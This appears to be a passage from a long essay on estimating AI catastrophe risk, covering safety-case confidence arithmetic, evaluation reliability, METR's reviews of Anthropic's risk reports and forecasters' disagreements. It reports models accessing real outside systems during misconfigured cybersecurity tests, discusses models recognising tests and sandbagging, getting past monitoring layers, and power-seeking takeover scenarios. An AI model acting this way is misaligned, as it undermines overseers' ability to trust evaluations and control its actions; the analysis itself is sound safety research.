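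Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out in December 2025 how such a calculation might go. They object that the safety frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for what a model can do, when the thing people care about is the harm that follows. Their method has six steps, which they have mainly tried out on cyberattacks:

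1. Choose scenarios, sorted by who attacks, whom they attack and by what means.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.
3. Estimate the factors for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as scores on standard tests, that could show how much help a model gives.
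5. Ask experts how a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

In an invented example, 100 groups each make two attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $5 million of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. If a model doubled their attempts and tripled their success rate, the total would rise to $60 million.

The experts give a range and a most likely value for each factor. A computer then draws a value from every range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible damages, which an analyst can use to find the probability that damage exceeds some amount. One advantage is that people can check the model against real figures. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the real figures hardly change, something in the model is wrong.

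Murray and colleagues concede that they cannot do much of this checking because there is little data yet on harm caused by AI. They also think their ranges and simulations allow overall conclusions with high confidence, which is more doubtful. A simulation deals only with parameter uncertainty, so if a test score understates what a model can do, or if the worst scenario is missing, every draw contains the same mistake. The method improves the model's output, but the reader still has to estimate the argument-failure probability.

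### Seven parts at 99.3%

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked out how sure a developer would have to be of each piece of its argument, using part of a published template. The template's main claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" because the system lacks the necessary abilities.

One branch deals with new kinds of attack. Developers can't test a model for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on detecting such attacks after release and switching the system off. The claimed maximum for this is seven days: up to one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to revise the safety case, and one for the company to take the system offline.

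Each of these three steps needs some evidence and a justification for thinking that the evidence is good enough, which makes six parts. The seventh part is a justification for thinking that the three steps together are sufficient.

Barrett and colleagues combined the parts in two ways. In the *product method*, the confidence in the whole is the confidence in each part, multiplied together:

P(whole) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

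In the *sum-of-doubts method*, they add up the doubts about the parts and subtract the total from 1:

P(whole) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

For illustration, they assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three pieces of evidence, and some doubt about the other four parts. The product method gave about 20%. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the other method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

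Barrett and colleagues then worked backward from a target of 95% confidence overall, assuming equal confidence p in each of the seven claims. The product method requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27%. The sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is 99.29%. They think it would be extremely difficult to reach about 99.3% for *any* of these claims, let alone all seven, and the seven claims are a small fragment of a much larger case. They add that even 95% may easily be too low where the potential harm is severe.

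The table extends the product method to stricter targets and to a larger case with 50 parts.

| Confidence wanted in the whole | Doubt allowed per part, 7 parts | Doubt allowed per part, 50 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 1 in 140 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | about 1 in 700 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 99.9% | about 1 in 7,000 | about 1 in 50,000 |

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their calculations. Both methods treat every claim as essential and equally important, so a more thorough case tends to get a lower confidence figure, as it does with Bloomfield and Rushby's older method. Several different arguments for the same claim could raise the confidence, but the fragment has none. The parts also aren't really independent, because the same team and budget may be responsible for the monitoring, the revisions and the shutdown.

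Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence, but only the product method does. The chance that something is wrong equals the sum of the doubts if no two of them can be true at once. Otherwise it is smaller, however the doubts are connected. Subtracting the sum from one therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance that nothing is wrong.

Connections between the parts could help the developer. If every doubt had the same cause, such as a cut to the shared budget, the seven parts would fail together or not at all, and 95% confidence in each would give 95% confidence in the whole. A shared cause helps in this case because the conclusion needs every part, but it is harmful when arguments are meant to back each other up, as in the two-legged safety cases.

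A 5% doubt about the claim also does not mean a 5% chance of disaster, because the claim could be false without a disaster following. If a major attack had a one-in-100 chance when the claim was false, the doubt would add one in 2,000 to the overall probability. A developer who is 95% confident in a case like this therefore cannot use it to support a risk estimate of one in a million, unless she can also show that disaster is very unlikely when the case fails.

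### What a test score shows

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, and the scores can depend heavily on how evaluators mark them. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon between 11 hours and more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Running more tasks would not have closed this gap, because it came from the choice of what to count as a success.

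Anthropic has made a similar point about its own work, warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Results can change with the order of the answer options, or with whether a question is multiple-choice. A model that handles a first message well may do worse by the fifth, which a test made of single questions would miss.

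In March 2026 METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests for Claude Opus 4.6 were. METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had failed to catch, which suggested that they had missed more. It also suspected that the model had sometimes recognized that it was being tested. These points make a clean test result weaker evidence of safety, though they don't show that the model was dangerous.

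### Test environments that were not sealed

A developer who tests a dangerous ability also assumes that the test itself does no harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

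Anthropic first found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident in it, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

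The first search was a small safety argument that rested on a false premise, that it covered every transcript that mattered. The fourth incident, from January, also bears on METR's March verdict on Opus 4.6, which relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. The incident involved an early version of that model in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote. But nobody noticed it for seven months, which makes an absence of *known* incidents weaker evidence than it looks.

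One outside partner built all the evaluations involved in the four incidents, so they are not four separate failures of containment. Fixing that one setup may remove the problem, which is reassuring, but it is worrying that a single mistake could go on affecting tests for half a year.

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from the letter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The explanation is somewhat persuasive, because a model that believes its targets are imaginary may behave differently toward real ones. However, a model could again mistake real targets for imaginary ones, and a risk assessment has to cover what it would do in that case.

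### Scenarios nobody has listed

Even perfect tests cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. This makes it hard to defend Anthropic's claim that its list of dangers is sufficient, or any total risk estimate made by adding up scenarios.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, compare AI with medicine. When a new drug comes out, regulators may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, what it costs and how to detect it. With advanced AI, they argue, many possible harms have neither happened nor occurred to anyone. They use a standard insurance formula to show what is missing. The total loss up to time t is

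X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a catastrophe happens on average once in 50 years and costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. But an insurer cannot estimate the typical size of Z without some idea of what could go wrong.

Carpenter and colleagues propose repeated rounds in which one group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates their probabilities and costs. Each round would move some events from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed". American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta.

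The proposal could push estimates down as well as up. Once someone has to spell out each step of a disaster, an underwriter may find that it is very unlikely. That would help with Sandberg's 5,000 invented disasters, most of which would probably turn out to be very unlikely. But spelling out the steps can't show that the list of disasters is complete. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organizations don't list possible misuses systematically.

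The usual way to handle unforeseen attacks is to monitor for them after release, and the template that Barrett and colleagues examined relies on this too. They noticed that the reasoning is circular. The developer monitors because she can't foresee the new attack. If she doubts the monitoring, she is supposed to estimate the resulting risk, which depends on how harmful the attack would be and how likely it is to go undetected. She can't estimate either without foreseeing the attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into recovering from attacks of any kind.

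### When the system can affect its own assessment

Unlike a strangelet, an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested, a possibility that Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model might then *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it can. It might do so because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because a poor score would make it more likely to be deployed or less closely monitored.

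In the second case, the same trait makes the model dangerous and the test unreliable. This is the shared cause that made the 1/P(not-A) limit on how far a report can lower a reader's estimate fail. If one model in 100 is dangerous and a set of tests catches nine in ten dangerous models with no false alarms, passing lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. If the dangerous models can recognize the tests and only one in ten is caught, passing lowers the risk only to about 0.9%.

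A company would find it hard to tell which of these situations it was in. If it tried its tests on models with known faults, the tests might well catch nine in ten. They may not do as well on unknown faults, because the faults a company knows about are mostly ones that were not hidden.

Models also help carry out the assessments. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler first scan had picked out of the 481 million. Its August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. Barrett and colleagues replaced a panel of human experts with language models so that others could reproduce the estimates, and Murray and colleagues are exploring the same idea. Infobae reports from the share filing that Claude writes code, runs experiments and generates training data for its successor, and audits its safety.

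Much of this work would not get done otherwise, since no team of people could read nine million transcripts. A model may also review another model's logs well. But if Claude models share a blind spot or a tendency, the reviewer may miss behavior in the logs that it would have shown itself. A second reviewer built by another company would be more independent, but the experiment with 27 student programs showed that people who work separately can still make the same mistakes.

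None of this is evidence that any model has deceived its assessors about a catastrophic ability. Anthropic told investors that it had found no sign in the four incidents of models coordinating or trying to evade oversight. But that finding rests largely on the transcripts and the monitoring, where such a problem would be hardest to see.

### What METR disputes

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its published verdicts separate the conclusion from the argument for it.

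| Date of review | Conclusion | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agrees: very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims are weak; the model may have recognized tests |
| May 2026, automated research | Agrees: very low | The evidence in the report is inadequate |
| November 2026, automated research | Agrees: low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

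By the time Anthropic wrote the report that METR reviewed in May, its models had become too good for most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

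An employee who thought the chance was one in 1,000 had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 49%. Even if all 16 employees had ticked it, the survey would not have supported "very low". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a percentage.

Five employees had at first given higher answers. Anthropic went back to them and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Selective follow-up is a problem even without pressure, because some of the people who answered "unlikely" might have moved the other way if Anthropic had questioned them too. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic had counted that person as agreeing that the model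 fell short.

METR also thought that full automation was the wrong subject for the survey question. AI could speed up research enormously by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction, so ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right, but Anthropic had given no argument for it and METR wanted to see one.

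In the terms used earlier, METR found the argument unsound and then used outside evidence to estimate the fallback probability, which was low. A reader who knew only that METR found the evidence inadequate, or only that it agreed with the conclusion, would misunderstand the review.

In October METR reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says that METR questions the methodology but affirms that risk is low.

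By November METR had much better access, including unpublished data and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In the share filing, Anthropic had warned investors that it measures this pace with lagging indicators and might not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. In May, METR had recommended that the company report more leading indicators, such as its spending on AI research.

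Anthropic could have vetoed the May and October reviews, but it didn't, and it redacted neither. Such a veto could mean that readers see only favorable verdicts, though people would have noticed if the May review had never appeared, because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was under way. In November Anthropic had a right to redact, and METR had a right to say publicly if it did so.

### The developers' replies

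Anthropic's August report describes safeguards that do not depend on its models being well behaved: monitoring of how staff use the models, reviews of code changes, sealed environments for testing, and protection against theft. The report calls catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If that means 60%, the safeguards reduce this part of the risk by a factor of two and a half. A low overall risk grade then has to come mostly from the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely, which depends on the alignment tests.

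Several safeguards are better than one only if they fail separately. According to Kumari, Anthropic accepts that models may understand their monitoring better than its researchers think, which could let a model get past more than one layer. Ordinary mistakes can also disable a layer, as when Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months.

Ryan reports that the company has hardened its test environments, temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection. The company also told investors that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Such a delay costs money, so it is better evidence of caution than a sentence in a report. These steps reduce the risk of known failures more than the risk of unknown ones.

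Anthropic has also responded by allowing outside review. In October 2026 it announced that a six-person team from METR would get the same access as employees. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much this would achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought six people could not audit such a company. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents and to leave something unreviewed.

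Krell's objection concerns what share of serious flaws the team would find, which determines how much a clean report should reassure anyone. Employee-level access should raise that share well above what Jurkovic and colleagues could find from a single document. The company could have done more already. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had the authority to request an outside review of the August report, had not done so.

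Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's November findings matched his own. He admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details of what is speeding up research are commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster too, which would increase the risk that worries METR. That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's reading of evidence they cannot see.

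## High AI risk estimates and the doubts of skeptics

Someone who doubts an argument for a large risk should usually lower her estimate of that risk, for the same reason that doubting an argument for a tiny risk usually means raising an estimate. How far she should lower it also depends on her fallback probability, so two readers with the same doubts about an argument can reach different estimates.

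### Six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful arguments of this kind, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He worries that capable AI systems may try to gain money, computing power or influence over people, because these help with almost any goal. He divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

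| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand the world strategically and outperform humans at powerful tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
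| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control of its future | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In May 2022, a year after he made the report public, he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Moderate changes to two of the six probabilities he multiplied would be enough to double the result, such as raising the first premise from 65% to 90% and the third from 40% to 60%.

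Carlsmith's 5% estimate already allows for any of the premises to be false. He gave a 35% chance that nobody would build such systems by 2070, so that outcome wouldn't mean his argument had failed. The argument fails if the chain of premises misdescribes the situation in a way that matters, for example if his probabilities are far off or he left out a route to catastrophe. He considers only power-seeking, and writes that there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI".

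Doubts about the chain could therefore raise or lower a reader's overall estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose she gives the chain an even chance of being sound. If she would put the risk at 0.1% were the chain unsound, her overall estimate is about 2.6%. If she would instead put it at 10%, because wars fought with AI or engineered diseases worry her more than power-seeking does, her overall estimate is 7.5%, which is higher than Carlsmith's original figure.

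### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Carlsmith's report for the same fallacy in a 2021 review.

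Part of the complaint is that people forget how much they would learn along the way. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of having a real hold on his party's voters. If he has it, he survives each stage with a probability of 95%, and if he doesn't, 40%. His chance of surviving the first stage is then

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%

Multiplying six chances of 51% together gives 1.8%. But a candidate who survives the first stage has shown some sign of having that hold, so his chance of surviving the second is 60%, and if he reaches the sixth, his chance of surviving it is 92%. His true chance of surviving all six is 15%, more than eight times the naive answer.

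AI could work the same way. If people had built very capable systems, found them hard to control and then watched some of them do a trillion dollars of damage, they would have learned a lot about what might happen next. Carlsmith's method takes this into account, since each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. It is harder to tell whether he raised the later probabilities enough, because he had to imagine that he had already been surprised several times.

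Yudkowsky also thinks that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, and that they list the stages of one route but forget other routes to the same outcome. Someone who gives 90% to each of ten steps that deserve 99% gets a combined probability of 35% instead of 90%.

Multiplying is still useful because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. Having to put a number on each step helps to correct this. However, the number of steps is partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's premises slightly and includes a separate claim that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. If Carlsmith added this as a seventh step at 80%, his 5% would fall to about 4%. But if he had already considered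 it when he chose 40% for another step, he would be counting the same doubt twice.

A forecaster can check for such mistakes by also calculating the probability of the opposite outcome. If four things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has an even chance, the probability of extinction is about 6%. If four things must all go right for humanity to survive, again with even chances, the probability of extinction is about 94%. Someone who finds both descriptions of AI plausible has to change some of her numbers, because the two results can't both be correct.

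Small differences at each step also compound. With six premises, a person who gives each one a 76% probability arrives at a risk of about 20%, while a person who gives each one 33% arrives at about 0.12%. Their estimates differ by a little more than a factor of two on each premise, but by a factor of more than 160 on the conclusion.

### Twenty-two forecasters

Two real groups of people reached those totals. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and paid them to find out why. It published the results in March 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

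Eleven participants were "skeptics". Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were "concerned", and included AI safety researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The organizers had picked people for the strength of their disagreement, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general. In the institute's larger tournament the year before, the median expert had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

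Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, where both had to summarize the other's view. They also put questions to outside experts and suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned 33 of these into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and set aside about an hour each for four questions.

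The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The strict definition required either human extinction or a collapse so severe that for a million years the population stays below a million or yearly output stays below a trillion dollars. Carlsmith's broader definition could also include a future in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines.

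| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but discussion with the skeptics doesn't seem to have been the main reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected.

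The skeptics' lowest forecast rose from one in a billion at the start to one in a million by the end. This thousandfold rise matches the one in Ord and colleagues' worked example, but it may not reflect new humility, because one skeptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, each group summarized the other's best arguments, and these summaries mostly matched the ones that group had written for itself. A few people still complained that their opponents had missed the point.

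### How much a crux would settle

If the groups disagreed mainly about what AI will do in the next few years, events by 2030 should bring them much closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking participants how likely each crux was to happen and what they would believe if it did. The strongest crux was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The table shows the answers of a typical pair, a skeptic and a concerned participant whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

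| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps accordingly gives

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

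The best question that 22 people found in two months would therefore close the gap by only about one percentage point. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at about 5% on a logarithmic measure, which is more sensitive to changes in very small probabilities. They didn't ask what would happen if several cruxes came true together, so events by 2030 could have a larger total effect.

Most of the expected agreement comes from Yael lowering her estimate if METR finds nothing. If METR did find these abilities, she and Blake would disagree more than before. The median skeptic would react much more strongly than Blake, raising her estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but she gave such a finding only a 1% chance. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a one in ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because her estimate should then already be above 0.1%.

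Several popular subjects were not cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the risk on learning whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, or whether it would write successful apps and academic articles by itself.

The two groups also agreed on some large questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, which included the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to become the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. Much of the gap in the headline figures therefore comes from disagreement about timing and about whether a disaster would kill nearly everyone.

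### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics pointed out that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that the world usually changes slowly, so anyone predicting its end has a lot to prove. The concerned group replied that when a more intelligent species arrives, others often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. On that view, the extraordinary claim is that people would go on living safely beside machines much smarter than themselves.

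Each group was in effect choosing a probability to fall back on if the detailed arguments about AI turned out to be worthless. The skeptics would fall back on the long record of human survival, and the concerned participants on the fate of the mammoths. Neither comparison is very close, because earlier inventions could not make their own plans, and humans, unlike the mammoths, are designing the thing that might wipe them out.

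A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that this also affected how the two sides calculated the risk. Skeptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplied the probabilities of everything that would have to go right for it to survive. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the other group was about the length of the chain of events leading to extinction.

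The skeptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments as a way to predict the future. One skeptic, Blake, said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory is firmly grounded in something like mathematics. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, though some of its members saw the problem. Stella, for example, wrote that arguments with many steps, vague terms and no direct evidence are often wrong.

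When the institute posted a summary online, readers disagreed about what this showed. One suggested that the concerned side needs long arguments because it has to explain why the future will break with the past, while a skeptic can simply say that nothing like this has ever happened. Another agreed, but thought long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He considered it strong evidence against such an argument if it couldn't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records.

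His point about the argument's persuasiveness is fair, but how much it bears on the argument's truth depends on whether those records apply to this question. It would help to know whether people who trust long arguments forecast better or worse than others. The institute would like to study this, and also whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on every subject or only on AI.

The two sides didn't trust each other's judgment either. The most informative question for the median skeptic was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. For the concerned group, one of the most informative was whether three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, but that question had no value for the median skeptic. One skeptic, Gus, explained that if these researchers didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should change his view just because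 they changed theirs.

### What has happened since

Some of the 2022 tournament's near-term forecasts can already be checked. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, its superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high-school students, in 2035, and its experts expected this in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that a follow-up that September found both groups had badly underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to test results that AI systems had since achieved.

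These forecasts come from the tournament, not from the 22 people who met in 2023. But all eleven skeptics had taken part in the tournament, and the failure is relevant to their method. A forecaster who assumes that things will change slowly has now been wrong by about ten years on a question about AI. Her 0.12% estimate rests partly on the same assumption, so she has some reason to trust it less.

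A skeptic can reply that the speed of progress was never her main reason for optimism. The skeptics already expected very capable AI this century, so the answers to questions about coding or mathematics would hardly have changed their estimates of the risk. They doubted that such systems would want to kill everyone or be able to, and a gold medal in mathematics is weak evidence about either.

The concerned participants also made a mistake about the near future. They often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, but within weeks several had substantially lowered them because politicians were paying attention. Most of the project's cruxes don't resolve until the end of 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 prove right.

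### Two ways to report a probability

People who argue about these figures don't always mean the same thing by them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, described the confusion in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). *Knightian uncertainty*, named for the economist Frank Knight, usually means uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. Ngo uses the term for possible flaws and gaps in a person's model of the world that the model can't account for.

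Under what Ngo calls *inside view norms*, a person reports her model output, P(X|A). Under *Knightian norms*, she first adjusts that figure for the chance that her model is wrong, and reports her overall probability, P(X). In Ngo's example, someone might be unable to imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate, yet report a 10% or even 30% chance of it, because people are bad at imagining such things.

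His reason is that someone who tried two hundred years ago to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023 would probably have missed computer science, even if she had spread her bets over every science she knew and every new one she could think of.

Ngo then imagines a conversation between a speaker who follows the first norm and a listener who follows the second. The speaker says the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90%. The listener assumes this figure already allows for error, and objects that nobody can foresee the future that well. The speaker insists that he has thought about it a lot. Both become frustrated, and they never discuss AI. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debates with Yudkowsky.

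He advises people to talk about their models. A speaker who says "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" lets the listener turn that into 10%, 50% or 90%, and ask about the paths. A speaker who does give a number should say whether it allows for model error. For example, a reader who takes Carlsmith's 5% for a model output may halve it to allow for mistakes, when Carlsmith may already have allowed for them in choosing each of his six probabilities.

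Ngo also explains how assumptions about the burden of proof can affect a risk estimate unnoticed. Suppose someone's model gives a 50% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of safety, and she keeps the other 30% for possibilities she can't foresee. If she thinks that people who predict catastrophe have to prove their case, she will add the 30% to safety and report a 50% risk. If she thinks that people who predict safety have to prove theirs, she will add it to catastrophe and report 80%. In the first case she assumes that every unforeseen possibility is safe, and in the second that every one is catastrophic. Ngo calls this rounding unprincipled, and admits that he does it himself.

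Some readers thought he was treating a real disagreement as a misunderstanding. One pointed to the economist Tyler Cowen, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether this is the right way to reason about AI, not about whether to say 90% or "at least 10%". Another complained that Knightian doubts are too easy to raise, because someone who says that the future is unpredictable gives critics nothing to attack, unlike someone who makes a twelve-step argument for danger. This reader wanted the doubters to explain why AI in particular is unpredictable, so that others could check their reasons too.

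### Doubt that doesn't reassure

Ngo's distinction helps the skeptics if allowing for error lowers a pessimist's estimate, but whether it does depends on her fallback probability. Another reader replied to his post that uncertainty about a model doesn't rule out a pessimistic conclusion unless a person's prior gives its own reasons for reassurance, and that his didn't. The table shows how a model output of 90% changes as people with different fallback probabilities come to doubt the model.

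| Fallback probability | Overall, if the model has a 20% chance of being wrong | Overall, if it has a 60% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 37% |
| 30% | 78% | 54% |
| 80% | 88% | 84% |

Someone in the bottom row can admit that her arguments are probably wrong and still expect a catastrophe. She may compare humanity to an animal facing a smarter competitor, which doesn't require a detailed theory of how the competition will go.

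Confusion about AI can itself be a reason to worry. A reader wrote that he was more pessimistic because he found it hard to predict when and how advanced AI would arrive. He argued that if researchers can't foresee when a system will start to understand its own situation, they will find it hard to make that system safe. An airline passenger would worry for the same reason on learning that the engineers don't understand their new engine.

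But an engine that engineers don't understand is dangerous only if people fly with it, and the engineers can keep it on the ground. So his argument is strongest if companies will put AI systems into use before they understand them. It is weaker if researchers' confusion makes companies slow down or keeps researchers from building very capable systems.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take skepticism further. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to estimate such a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, but they think no past cases are similar enough. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid strike, but nobody has such a theory about AI and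 society. The third is personal judgment, and they see no reason for a government to rely on it.

The skeptics don't think a good forecasting record settles their doubts, because the usual scores barely penalize mistakes about rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to every disaster on a list and another gives 0.01%. If no disaster happens, it takes about 300 questions to confidently reject the 1% figure. Few people have answered that many questions about rare disasters, and nobody can build a track record on human extinction.

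The adversarial collaboration supports much of this. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods, and that most of what we know about forecasting skill comes from questions about the next two years. The answers they collected were also sometimes unstable. In a quick forecast, concerned participants gave a median 37% risk of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. After an hour's thought, their median was 17%, below the group's starting point.

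Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is large or negligible, and should not restrict people's freedom because of estimates that reasonable people can reject.

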